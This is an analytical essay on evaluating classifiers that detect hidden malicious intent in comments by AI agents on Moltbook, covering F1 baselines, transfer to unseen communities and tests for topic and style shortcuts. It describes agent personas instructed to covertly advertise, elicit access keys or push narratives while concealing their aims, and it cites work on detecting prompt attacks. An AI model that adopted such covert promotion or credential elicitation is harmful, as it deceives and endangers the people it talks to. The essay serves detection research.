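A program that flags every comment without reading it has a higher F1 than either classifier in both tests. Heavy flagging tends to raise F1 at this base rate, and both classifiers flag fairly cautiously, so we can learn little about them from these F1 scores alone. No moderator would flag everybody, and both classifiers do separate malicious from benign comments better than chance.

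On a real platform, false positives would be the bigger problem. If 1% of comments in a new community were malicious, BERT would flag about 34 benign comments for every malicious one it caught, and the zero-shot prompt would flag about 26. Neither would be accurate enough to remove comments automatically, but they might help select comments for human review or agents for further scrutiny.

### Harder comments or failed transfer?

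The zero-shot prompt can serve as the reference classifier. If the comments in m/art and m/politics contained much less evidence of their purpose, it should have done worse there too. Its recall rose instead, but so did its FPR, so the higher recall is partly the result of flagging more comments of both kinds.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose each classifier has an underlying score for every comment, the scores of malicious and benign comments follow two normal curves of equal width, and the classifier flags comments that score above a fixed threshold. One pair of recall and FPR then determines the AUC. The zero-shot prompt's AUC is about 0.80 in the seen communities and 0.78 in the unseen ones, while BERT's falls from about 0.77 to 0.71. The second decimals aren't reliable, because the normal curves are an assumption and a model that outputs a single word has no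 visible score. The contrast between the classifiers is more reliable than any of the four values.

On this reading, the unseen communities are at most slightly harder to judge, and BERT performs worse there mostly because what it learned from comments about code and coins helps less with comments about art and travel. Its threshold is not the main problem, because its FPR hardly changed. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed malicious comments, but reaching the same recall as in the seen communities would produce more false flags than it does there.

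The zero-shot prompt, by contrast, ranks comments about as well as before but flags 13% of the benign ones instead of 8%, possibly because honest participation in some of these communities resembles a malicious type. Arguing for a view in m/politics can look like narrative pushing, and an irrelevant joke in m/shitposts can look like spam. A breakdown of the FPR by community would show whether those two account for the increase.

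Qwen3-8B is an imperfect reference because it is a small model and also wrote a third of the test comments. It could have done badly on the seen communities for reasons specific to the model. For example, training on a lot of ordinary crypto discussion might make it miss covert promotion of crypto tools. Its steady AUC would then hide a real increase in difficulty in the unseen communities.

### How much weight the drop can bear

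BERT's training data contain only 69 malicious comments from seven communities, or about ten per community and two or three of each intent type within a community. Models like BERT normally need far more examples to learn a subtle distinction, so these results show how a classifier performs when trained on very little data. A classifier trained on 20,000 examples could transfer much better to new communities, or it could transfer worse, because more data from the same seven communities would let it fit their peculiarities more closely.

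Spam is an extreme case, because BERT had at most three examples to train on, and fewer if any went into the 20% held back. Under the usual weighting by inverse frequency, each would count 40 times as much as an organic comment, so what BERT learned about spam would depend on the wording of two or three texts. By the same subtraction as before, spam makes up about 26% of the malicious comments in the ID test and 29% in the OOD test. Much of BERT's low recall in both tests may therefore come from spam, which it had too few examples to learn.

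Part of the drop could come from the community tag alone, the name at the start of BERT's input. If the few training comments from m/usdc happened to be mostly malicious, BERT could learn to associate that name with malicious intent. That would help in the ID test, where the name appears again, but not in m/travel, whose name was not in the training data. A quick test would be to replace every name with the same neutral word and retrain, though the classifier would also lose legitimate information about what is normal in each community.

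The way the builders chose the final model may also matter. They held back 20% of the training data for validation, so they selected the version of BERT that did best in familiar communities. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a solution whose validation matched the test more closely, from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Entrants had to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a given rule, and the test included rules absent from the training data. The solution held out one rule at a time for validation, then trained the final model on all the training rules. Holding out each of Molt-Intent's seven communities in turn would take seven short training runs.

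The margins of error are also wide. If the test comments were independent, the 95% interval for BERT's nine-point drop in recall would be about 3 to 15 points, but the three comments from each persona are not independent. If BERT always got all three right or all three wrong, the interval would run from a two-point rise to a 20-point drop. An interval that accounted for the actual dependence would lie between these two. Neither interval accounts for how the result might vary with a different choice of six communities or another training run.

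### What the first version of the paper shows

In May 2026, the same research group released an earlier version of the paper, *Moltbook Moderation* (Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). It used smaller test sets with very little spam and gave results separately for each agent model. BERT's binary F1 for comments changed as follows.

| Model that wrote the comments | BERT, seen | BERT, unseen | Zero-shot, seen | Zero-shot, unseen |
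|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.495 | 0.512 | 0.424 | 0.539 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.601 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.558 | 0.469 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

In communities unseen during training, BERT scored lower on comments by Mistral and Llama but slightly higher on those by Qwen3. Someone who had tested only Qwen3 agents would have concluded that BERT carries over to new communities without loss. Each ID score rests on 106 malicious comments, so recall alone could be off by nine or ten points either way, and chance might explain all of the difference between the three models. But the order is the same on posts, where the drop is smallest for Qwen3 and largest for Llama. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two results aren't fully independent because posts and comments share their personas.

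The average drop was about 0.045 in the first version and is 0.086 in the current one. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the added spam raised the share of malicious comments in the seen communities from 37% to 43%. Flagging every comment there now gives an F1 of 0.61, up from 0.54. Both versions show an average drop and a rise in the zero-shot prompt's F1.

The first version also shows that BERT's results had a standard deviation of exactly zero over three runs, for every agent model and both kinds of text. Evidently the runs repeated one trained model instead of training three. The figures therefore don't measure how much BERT's scores depend on the random seed. The seed made a large difference for the ordinary bot detector that Qiao and colleagues retrained.

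Averaging the three agent models gives a picture of the other methods. The averages are arithmetic from the first version's figures.

| Method | Comments, seen | Comments, unseen | Posts, seen | Posts, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Self-consistency | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Chain of thought | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Self-refine | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
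| Zero-shot with searched prompt | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

On comments, every prompted method scores higher in the unseen communities than in the seen ones, and only BERT scores lower. The five prompted methods all use Qwen3-8B, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

Voting over eleven answers did no better than using one answer, evidently because the model repeats the same mistakes. Chain of thought made results worse, and so did self-refine on comments. The agents were instructed to sound harmless, so a model that reasons at length about a comment may well accept a harmless explanation for it. This is a guess, because the first version reports F1 but not the recall and false positive rate needed to confirm it. A reasoning step may also help a stronger model more than one with eight billion parameters.

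The searched prompt comes from Bot-Mod, the researchers' method of questioning agents, but here it is used with only the comment. An automated search over 107 experiments, scored on the training set, produced a prompt that describes the model as a vigilant moderator, sceptical of disguised malicious bots. The final classification is a vote of five answers. This prompt did best of the content-only methods on comments, in both seen and unseen communities. But telling a model to be suspicious will make it flag more comments, which can raise F1 here even when the model is no better at detecting intent.

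Identifying the specific intent of a malicious comment is harder than flagging it, and BERT does this badly even in the communities it was trained on. Among the malicious comments that each method correctly flagged, the zero-shot prompt had an average macro-F1 over the intent types of 0.56 in seen communities and 0.48 in unseen ones, while BERT had 0.34 and 0.39. BERT had about 21 training examples for most of the malicious types, which was apparently enough to learn to flag malicious comments but not to identify their intent.

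### Posts

The results on posts are more favorable to BERT. In the first version, it was the best content-only method on posts from seen communities, with an average F1 of 0.77 against 0.70 for the zero-shot prompt. On posts from unseen communities, it fell to 0.68, behind the zero-shot prompt at 0.71. The current version shows the same pattern. Calculated the same way as for comments, BERT's recall on posts falls from about 65% in seen communities to 48% in unseen ones, while the zero-shot prompt stays near 59% in both.

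This is clearer evidence of failed transfer than the comments provide, because the drop is larger and the reference doesn't change. What BERT learned from the posts helped it outperform a general language model, but most of it applied only to the communities in the training data.

BERT has less to learn from comments than from posts. Its recall on comments from seen communities, 45%, is below its recall on posts from unseen ones. A builder who wants to moderate comments therefore loses more recall by moving from posts to comments (20 points) than by moving to new communities (nine points). Readers would not see this in an advertisement that gave a classifier's results on posts, or on posts and comments combined.

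### Transfer to private conversations

The researchers also ran their classifiers on SE-VSim, a set of simulated LinkedIn chats that Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) created for *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*. In each chat, one agent plays an academic funder, a journalist or a recruiter, and another plays the target, whose personality is described in its prompt. Of the 1,350 ten-turn conversations, 900 are attempts to extract sensitive information and 450 are benign.

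BERT scored an F1 of 0.749 on the opening messages and 0.499 on the third messages. Flagging every message as malicious would score 0.80 if two thirds of the test messages were malicious, as in the full dataset, and 0.67 if half were. BERT therefore did slightly worse or slightly better than flagging everything on the opening messages, depending on the mix, and worse on the third messages in either case.

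This test changes the platform, the topic, the model that wrote the text, and the way the prompts were written, all at once. The malicious conversations also all have the same kind of aim, which would count as elicitation in Molt-Intent. The fall between the first and third messages is easier to interpret, since the agents and their aims stay the same. An opening message, like a post, has to explain who is writing and why, while a third message, like a comment, answers whatever came before and may make little sense alone.

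The benign and malicious prompts printed in SE-VSim's appendix differ in more than the goal, which is supposed to be the only difference. The malicious one specifies an agent that is "highly aggressive and stealthy" and won't give up, while the role prompts without a malicious goal instruct the agent to invent an employer and a background for the other person. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising pushiness or invented career details, without detecting any attempt to extract information.

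Kumarage and colleagues tested their own detectors, which read the whole conversation. A zero-shot GPT-4o model had an accuracy of 57.8% and an F1 of 0.271. These figures fit a test set that is half malicious. If so, the model found about 16% of the attacks and wrongly flagged almost none of the other conversations. The figures can't both be right if two thirds of the test conversations are malicious, because a detector that missed so many attacks would have a much lower accuracy.

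F1 overstates how much the smaller Llama 3 8B improved when its prompt included one malicious and one benign example. Its F1 rose from 0.407 to 0.679, but its accuracy rose only from 52% to 58%. By the same arithmetic, recall went from 33% to 89% and the FPR from 29% to 73%. The two examples mainly taught the model to flag most conversations, and its new F1 is almost exactly what it would score by flagging all of them.

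They also varied which role the examples came from, which is a small test of transfer. Matching the example to the role being tested made little difference. Averaged over the three roles, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.52 with a matching example and 0.50 with a non-matching one, and Llama 3 had 0.68 in both cases. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the models struggle to generalise to roles absent from their examples. The role being tested mattered more. GPT-4o's F1 on journalists was between 0.28 and 0.35 whichever example it had. Journalists ask probing questions as part of the job, so an attack in that role probably looks more like an honest comment. The low scores for journalists reflect harder comments rather than failed transfer, and a builder who read them as poor generalisation would collect the wrong data.

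The best result, an F1 of 0.815, came from a system that combines several models and also receives a description of the target's personality, which a moderator wouldn't have. The detectors did best on failed attacks, in which the attacker kept asking openly for information, and did worse when the attacker only built up trust. A comment on Moltbook is more likely to resemble the trust-building attacks.

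### Moderation models on unseen subreddits

Researchers have much more data on how people break rules on Reddit than on what agents secretly intend. Several groups have tested models on communities or rules absent from training. *CPL-NoViD* (2023), an early example, used a prompted language model to predict rule violations. It beat an older type of network in most of the unseen subreddits tested, though its performance varied by type of rule.

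*Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) trains models that take a comment and all the rules of its community as input and identify the rule the comment breaks. Because the input includes the rules, the models don't have to infer a new community's norms from its name. The training data came from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of similar sites that publishes its moderation logs. The models performed worse in unseen communities and on unseen rules, but still better than earlier models, including *CPL-NoViD*.

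Their Reddit dataset has 50,732 comments from 2,264 communities, about 22 per community. Molt-Intent has slightly more training comments per community, 27, but far fewer communities. A model trained on thousands of communities gains little from learning the peculiarities of any one, but BERT was trained on only seven, most of them about similar things. For someone extending Molt-Intent on a limited budget, 30 comments from each of 50 new communities would probably improve transfer more than another 1,500 from the same seven, though nobody has tested this for intent.

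The problem remains hard for general language models. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities, in nine languages, and asked models to choose the violated rule, if any, from the community's list. Even GPT-5.2, with reasoning effort set high, did only slightly better than a trivial baseline. Larger models and more context brought marginal gains. Violations of rules that nearly all communities have, such as those on civility and self-promotion, were easier to detect than others.

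Some rules seem to be hard for any model. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) ran a different system on the same benchmark and compared its accuracy on each cluster of similar rules with that of GPT-5.2. The rank correlation was about 0.84, even though GPT-5.2 had received images and more of the discussion. Systems this different probably fail on the same rules because the material is hard, not because of what either one learned. For Molt-Intent, the same comparison by community and intent type would be more useful than another average.

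Classifiers also do worse on unseen subreddits because moderation standards differ. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) finds that subreddits with the same norm, such as "be civil", judge violations of it by different criteria. Moderators in one community may remove a comment that another would accept, so a classifier can correctly apply what it learned and still be wrong by the local standard. Molt-Intent excludes this cause because its labels come from the agent's persona, so covert promotion is malicious in m/art for the same reason as in m/crypto. Drops measured on Reddit therefore combine failed transfer with changes in what the labels mean, and their size does not show how much an intent classifier's performance would drop.

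The datasets also select comments differently. In the Reddit data that Samory and colleagues use, a removed comment counts only if a moderator publicly cited the rule it broke, so the violations are ones that a person noticed and could explain by pointing at the text. A model trained on Reddit's self-promotion removals would learn what advertising looks like when moderators catch it, but the promoters in Molt-Intent have instructions to avoid looking like that. The Reddit data could still help a classifier detect spam, because Molt-Intent has almost no spam to train on and the offence is usually visible in the comment itself.

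## Testing whether a classifier has learned intent, topic or style

A classifier learns any feature that separates malicious comments from benign ones in its training data. A shortcut is a feature, such as the word "wallet" or a phrase that one agent model often uses, that predicts the label without being evidence of the agent's aim. A good score on data collected in the same way as the training data doesn't rule out shortcuts, because they predict the label there too.

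### How harm comes to track topic

On Moltbook, a text's topic predicts its harm label well enough that any classifier could rely on topic instead of intent. *Form Without Function* labels each of its 2.49 million posts and comments with a topic and a harm level.

| Topic | Items | Safe | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 208,468 | 37.93% | 0.16% | 3.00% | 48.46% |
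| Promotion | 422,513 | 37.67% | 0.04% | 15.83% | 19.24% |
| Technology | 515,775 | 66.93% | 0.50% | 8.56% | 10.47% |
| Politics | 7,642 | 0.22% | 35.61% | 4.55% | 8.82% |
| Viewpoint | 534,596 | 10.00% | 5.41% | 13.98% | 0.25% |
| Identity | 560,481 | 16.79% | 3.01% | 38.27% | 0.06% |

(The rest of each row is "edgy", meaning irony or mild provocation.)

By these figures, a rule that marks every item about economics as malicious would have a precision of 48%, a false-positive rate of about 5% and a recall between 42% and 56%. The recall is uncertain because applying the percentages to all nine topics gives about 241,000 malicious items, while the study's own count is 179,136. A developer who saw only these scores might think the rule had learned something about malice, even though it uses only the topic.

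Part of the link between economics and malice is surely real, since token trading attracts scammers, but part may come from the labelling. The study assigned both topic and harm by nearest reference point. If most of the malicious posts behind those reference points were about tokens, a harmless comment about tokens would fall near them because of its subject and could be labelled malicious. A classifier trained and tested on such labels could score very well by learning topic instead of intent. Checking this would require people to read a sample of the economics items labelled malicious.

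The subject of the thread is a weaker guide. Only about a fifth of malicious comments reply to malicious posts, and 29.8% of toxic comments reply to toxic posts, whereas 61.0% of safe comments reply to safe ones. *Form Without Function* concludes that commenters often bring the harm into threads that were safe or merely edgy, but the figures show only that the post had a different label, which could be another harmful one. Both the malicious and toxic matches are well above chance, so a classifier given the post's title could gain a little by flagging every reply in a heated thread, but it would wrongly flag the harmless replies too.

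Harmful items also cluster by author, with ten of the 30,528 authors writing 20.5% of them. Agents are easy to identify by their style, so a classifier could catch a fifth of the harmful items by recognising those ten authors.

### What a test on unseen communities leaves open

Holding out whole communities removes shortcuts specific to particular communities, but not those that all of them share, such as the habits of one agent model. Molt-Intent may contain another shared shortcut, because its malicious personas are all instructed never to name their community. If benign agents sometimes write "here in m/coding" and malicious ones never do, a classifier could treat the missing name as a sign of malice in any community. That would raise its score on unseen communities without helping it recognize intent. Counting how often each class names its community would take a few minutes and show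 whether the classes differ in this way.

Data from the real platform have a different weakness, because a Moltbook community's name is a poor guide to its subject. *Form Without Function* reports that 92.5% of the 863 communities with at least ten posts contained nearly every topic in similar proportions, and that m/travel contained no travel content. Holding out the real m/travel therefore removes hardly any subject matter from the training data, so a classifier that relies on topic would still pass the test. In Molt-Intent, by contrast, the personas fit their communities' names, so holding out m/travel does remove most talk of travel.

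Research on malicious prompts gives the clearest measurements of what happens when the shared features change too. These prompts are written to make a language model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in an email or a web page. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and ordinary prompts, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in standard cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

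Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. These one-sided datasets don't explain the whole gap, though. On a dataset that was half malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not, although the two figures use different samples. Some of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores across the held-out datasets, because a different classifier scores each one and their scores may not be comparable.

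Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset at a time understates the loss in real use when the datasets share a methodology, as Molt-Intent's communities all do. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) applies a fixed version of the same test to prompts, training on 18 datasets and keeping nine out entirely, after removing duplicates within and across datasets. Malicious prompts make up 16% of its familiar test data and 3.5% of the unfamiliar data, so F1 would fall on the unfamiliar data even for a classifier with no shortcuts.

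### Classifiers that see only part of the input

The easiest check is to train several classifiers on the same data, each with limited inputs, and compare their performance with the full classifier's. One receives only the community's name, another only the topic words, and a third only features of style, such as comment length, sentence length, punctuation and the rate of questions. A fourth can receive only the title of the post being replied to. None of these inputs contains an explicit statement of what the agent wants. If the full classifier has an AUC of 0.80 and the style classifier reaches 0.77, style alone could account for nearly all of the result.

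The classifier that uses only the community's name needs to be tested on communities seen in training, because it has no basis for judging comments from a community whose name is new to it. Its performance on the familiar communities measures how unevenly malicious comments are spread across them, and therefore how much the community tag at the start of BERT's input could have helped.

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) ran such a check on datasets of human and automated Twitter accounts in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They trained decision trees limited to four yes-or-no questions about an account. On seven of the ten datasets with a published best result, the trees came within five percentage points of its accuracy. On cresci-2017, a widely used dataset, asking only whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98%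 accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had found them because they used that word. On another dataset, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82%, partly because the dataset's creators had automatically labelled every verified account as human.

A simple rule may work well only because the task is simple, so Hays and colleagues also trained a more flexible classifier on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. If bots differed from people in some simple way, that difference should have carried over. Balanced accuracy was between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The other three shared data or collection methods with the training sets. High scores from a simple rule, together with poor transfer, suggest that the scores reflect how the data were collected.

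For a classifier that adds up weighted features, a builder can also look for the features that depend on one source. Fomin calls the measure retention:

retention = smallest weight after leaving out any one dataset / weight with all datasets.

Suppose a classifier trained on seven communities gives "wallet" a weight of 1.2, which drops to 0.1 when m/crypto is left out. Its retention is 0.1/1.2, or 0.08, so the word probably works as a cue only because of m/crypto. The phrase "worth a look" has a weight of 0.8, which drops no lower than 0.7 whichever community is left out, so its retention is 0.88. The phrase could still be a habit of one agent model, because any cue that occurs in every community keeps its weight in this test.

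By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in one model and 44% in another. The share depends a good deal on the cutoff. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5, but in the first model a cutoff of 0.3 would have given 14% and 0.7 would have given 56%. With only 189 training comments, as in Molt-Intent, weights would also fluctuate by chance.

Neither method shows that the full classifier relies on a shortcut. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features found on the first model, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Comparing errors gives a builder somewhat better evidence. If the full classifier and the style classifier wrongly flag largely the same benign comments, it becomes much more likely that both rely on style. A poor result from every handicapped classifier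 is only mildly reassuring, since it rules out only the features the builder thought of.

### Test sets that cross topic with intent

To learn how the full classifier uses topic, the builder needs test comments in which topic and intent vary independently. In an invented example, a classifier flags 85% of comments about finance and 15% of comments about travel, whatever their intent. The builder has collected 200 comments on each subject, and malicious agents write about finance more often than travel.

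| Collected test set | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 136 of 160 | 34 of 40 |
| Travel | 6 of 40 | 24 of 160 |

The classifier correctly labels 142 malicious and 142 benign comments out of 400, or 71%. Now suppose the builder collects 100 comments for each combination of intent and topic. The classifier flags 85 malicious and 85 benign comments about finance, and 15 of each about travel. It is right on 200 of the 400 comments, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

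If the builder reverses the original link, with 160 malicious comments about travel and 40 about finance, accuracy falls to 29%. A score far below 50% on a balanced test is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a classifier that had learned nothing would score near 50%.

Most real classifiers will fall between this one and the ideal. The second column below shows an invented classifier that responds to both topic and intent.

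| | Topic only | Topic and intent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious finance comments flagged | 85% | 90% |
| Benign finance comments flagged | 85% | 50% |
| Malicious travel comments flagged | 15% | 50% |
| Benign travel comments flagged | 15% | 10% |
| Accuracy, collected set | 71% | 82% |
| Accuracy, equal cells | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy, link reversed | 29% | 58% |
| Difference made by intent, same topic | 0 points | 40 points |
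| Difference made by topic, same intent | 70 points | 40 points |

The last two rows are the most useful, and they don't require equal cells. A builder can get them from the collected set by computing recall and FPR separately for each topic. The drawback is that the combinations that matter most are rare, so each estimate rests on few comments. With 34 of 40 benign finance comments flagged, the true FPR could plausibly be from 71% to 93%.

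In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the reversed version of this test on misinformation detectors. They labelled texts from 16 datasets by sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable a text is to a language model), then built splits in which the link between each of these and the truth label was reversed between training and testing. For comparison, they trained on random samples of the same size. On one collection of rumours, DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was 89.7% accurate with random training data and 31.0% accurate when the link with sentiment was reversed. Reversing the link with topic on the same collection lowered accuracy much less, from 79.7% to 64.1%.

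Accuracy did not change on some datasets, and on one it rose from 50% to 100% when the link with style was reversed, which suggests that some of the test sets were tiny. But large drops were common enough to show that the kind of model used on Molt-Intent will rely on topic or tone when either one predicts the label in the training data.

Making a crossed set of agents' comments requires inventing some scenarios. Molt-Intent's covert advertisers promote products that suit their communities, such as wallets and closed-source tools, so a crossed set needs sincere agents that recommend the same products. It also needs elicitation in communities where nobody discusses access keys. In a travel community, for example, an agent might ask how others store scans of their passports. Six topics and five intent types make 30 combinations. With 100 comments per combination, which gives each a margin of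 error of up to about ten percentage points, the set would need 3,000 comments, more than all of Molt-Intent's test comments combined.

A classifier may flag more benign comments on one topic than on another without using topic as a shortcut for intent. Benign comments about finance, for example, may look more like promotion to anyone, because finance is full of products. If the classifier flags half of them and human readers who can't see the labels do too, the classifier is responding to real ambiguity. A test set that crosses intent with topic separates intent only from the topics its builder chose. The malicious comments on every topic could still share a style, which the classifier could learn instead of intent.

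### Matched pairs that differ only in aim

Paired personas control for everything except the aim, including features nobody has thought of. The builder writes one persona, then a second version that changes only the wording of the aim. In the wallet example, both versions describe an agent that helps others store coins and uses Pinemark, but one adds that Pinemark's maker pays the operator and that the agent should steer readers towards the app. Both versions run on the same model with the same settings and reply to the same post. The classifier scores both replies, and the result is the share of pairs in which the malicious reply scores higher, counting ties as half.

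If a classifier has an AUC of 0.85 on ordinary test comments but ranks only 55 of 100 pairs correctly, most of what it uses is unrelated to intent. With 100 pairs, a 55% score is compatible with guessing, but also with a true rate of 60%. With 400 pairs, the margin of error shrinks to about five points.

Some pairs will be impossible to rank because the agent ignored its instructions and wrote an innocent comment. Two readers should therefore try to rank the pairs first, so that the builder can report the classifier's score separately for the pairs in which readers saw a difference. Otherwise, a score near 50% could mean either that the classifier is bad or that the comments contain no evidence of intent.

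Telling an agent to pursue an aim covertly adds both the aim and the secrecy to the prompt, and the secrecy may itself change how the model writes, for example by making it hedge more or avoid talking about itself. A third version of the persona can separate the two effects by giving the agent something harmless to conceal, such as the country its owner lives in. If the classifier flags these agents as often as the advertisers, it has learned to detect concealment. That could be useful to a moderator, but many operators have innocent reasons to keep things private.

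The SE-VSim chats are the closest existing data, although their benign and malicious prompts differ in more than the goal. Al-Lawati and colleagues report F1 scores over the whole set, 0.649 for BERT and 0.771 for the zero-shot prompt, but these don't use the pairing. Comparing the classifier's scores for the same recruiter with and without the goal would be more informative.

### Benign comments about scams and credentials

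A classifier that has learned the vocabulary of attacks will also flag comments that warn about them. To test for this, the builder collects benign comments that describe a phishing message, explain how to replace a leaked key, ask which login method is safest, or openly disclose that the agent's owner sells the product under discussion. The builder then runs the classifier on these comments without changing the threshold. If the false positive rate is 5% on ordinary benign comments from the same communities and 40% on these, the classifier is reacting to the subject of security.

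Moltbook has plenty of suitable material for this test. Among 587 texts selected with attack-related patterns, *Form Without Function* found one cluster of nine about understanding and analysing attacks, and another of eleven near-identical commands for guessing passwords. A list of dangerous words would match both clusters. However, nobody knows the aims behind real comments, and a scam warning can itself be bait, so comments from benign test personas are the safer choice.

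Fomin found a large effect of this kind in prompted classifiers. The same language model detected between 11% and 93% of the attacks hidden in outside text, depending on which of four wordings of the instruction it was given. The wording that reached 93% asked the model to act as a security analyst. Its false positive rate was 18.9% overall, but 91.1% on benign emails from a dataset that consists mostly of such attacks. The model was evidently flagging that type of email whether or not it contained an attack. A builder who tells a moderator model to be suspicious, as the searched prompt for Molt-Intent does, should expect a similar effect and check for it.

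A classifier may pass this test because it has learned to recognize the intent behind warnings, or because it has learned that words like "scam" and "phishing" usually occur in harmless comments. Testing it on malicious comments that pose as warnings can distinguish these explanations. For example, an agent might write that a leak has exposed many keys and that others should paste theirs into a checker. If the classifier misses most of these comments but catches other kinds of elicitation, it is still relying on particular words rather than intent.

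### Paraphrase by another model

Rewording comments while keeping their intent tests whether a classifier relies on style. A model from a different family rewrites every test comment, benign and malicious, under instructions to preserve the content. Two people who don't know the labels then judge whether each rewrite gives the same grounds for suspicion as the original. The builder removes comments that fail this check and reports how many of each class were removed. If the classifier's AUC then drops from 0.80 to 0.60 while the readers still tell malicious comments from benign ones as well as before, much of the classifier's performance depended on the original wording.

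Human readers need to check the rewritten comments because the rewriting model can remove the evidence of intent. A covert recommendation depends on small choices, such as mentioning a product in passing, and a model asked for a clear paraphrase may omit the product or advertise it openly. The model may also refuse to rewrite a comment. When Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rewrite misinformation in the voice of people of a given age or gender, it often refused on the grounds that the passage was false. If refusals occurred in only one class, the classifier could use them to identify the label.

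Even a faithful paraphrase can lower the score because the classifier was not trained on the rewriter's style. A useful control is to have the agent model that wrote each comment paraphrase it too. This changes about as many words but keeps the model's writing habits, so a much larger drop with the other rewriter suggests that the classifier relies on those habits. The builder should check both the AUC and the FPR at the old threshold, as with a new community.

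Wan and colleagues used rewriting in a harsher test, linking the kind of rewriting to the truth label in training and reversing that link in testing. BERT's average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 17.3%. The drop came from the planted link, because rewriting without the reversal changed the scores only slightly, and human checkers, with an average accuracy of 91.2%, confirmed that rewriting had preserved the texts' authenticity. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) had earlier reported the same weakness on a smaller scale. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 0.608 to 0.415 when a planted link between formality and rating was reversed.

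The scores of prompted language models fell only slightly in the experiments of Wan and colleagues, from 53.9% to 52.6% for Mistral and from 58.8% to 54.8% for Llama 3. These models had the advantage of no training data from which to learn the planted cue, but they also started not far above guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. BERT's score also fell little when the planted cue was the supposed age or gender of the writer. Human annotators couldn't recognise those traits in the text either (kappa 0.035, against 0.902 for tone, sentiment and word choice), so the text hardly contained the cue. Researchers need to confirm that a test changed a feature before they conclude that a classifier ignores it.

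Planted cues show how easily a type of model picks up shortcuts, but not whether a particular finished classifier has done so. The plain paraphrase test is better for that. Work on social bots uses rewriting to measure how well a detector works when bots are disguised. *CSC* (2026) replaced the text of selected bots with matched human text and left their profiles and connections alone, while *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) rewrote bots' tweets to match the surface statistics of human ones. A text classifier should fail when all the evidence is removed from the text, so failing there doesn't indicate a shortcut.

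### New agent models, persona writers and intent types

Paraphrasing imitates a change of author, but the builder can also change the author directly. With Molt-Intent, the builder can train on comments by two of the agent models and test on comments by the third, then repeat this with each of the other two held out. Each training set loses about a third of its 189 comments, so the builder needs to compare the result with that of a classifier trained on equally few comments by all three models. If performance is lower on the held-out model, and a reference classifier does at least as well on that model's comments as on the others, the classifier was relying on how particular models write. A good result applies only to similar models, because all three are small and a few years old, and agents on newer models may conceal their intent more skilfully.

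GPT-5 wrote all of Molt-Intent's personas, and it may tend to write covert advertisers as the same character, perhaps a friendly veteran who has "tried everything". Comments by all three agent models would then share that character, and a classifier could learn to recognize it instead of the intent. Testing for this requires keeping the agent models and communities the same while using new personas from another model and, ideally, some from people who have run advertising or phishing campaigns. A drop in the classifier's performance could mean that it relied on GPT-5's characters, but it could also mean that agents with the new personas hide their aims better. Human readers can help separate these explanations by showing whether the new comments are harder for them too.

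Leaving one intent type out of training tests whether the classifier has learned something that malicious comments have in common. Suppose the training data contain promotion, narrative pushing and spam but no elicitation, and the test compares elicitation with benign comments. If the AUC is still 0.75, the classifier has learned a shared feature. That feature could be a general sign of a hidden aim or an effect of the shared secrecy instruction, and only the matched pairs with a harmless secret can distinguish the two. A fall to 0.50 is no reason to suspect a shortcut, because promotion and elicitation look different, and a classifier can learn real signs of promotion without learning to detect elicitation.

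Results for a held-out type can also depend heavily on the underlying model. One of Fomin's held-out sets contains attacks on agents that use software tools. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of these attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none, although both had an AUC above 0.99 in ordinary cross-validation.

### When topic is legitimate evidence

Topic can be evidence of intent, so it may be wrong to treat it as a contaminant. If a fifth of finance comments are malicious and only 2% of travel comments are, a sensible moderator will look harder at finance. Bayes' rule supports this, with each topic's share of malicious comments as the base rate. If a comment's wording is four times likelier from a malicious agent than from a benign one, the comment has a 50% chance of being malicious in finance and a 7.5% chance in travel, so the same wording justifies a flag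 in finance but not in travel.

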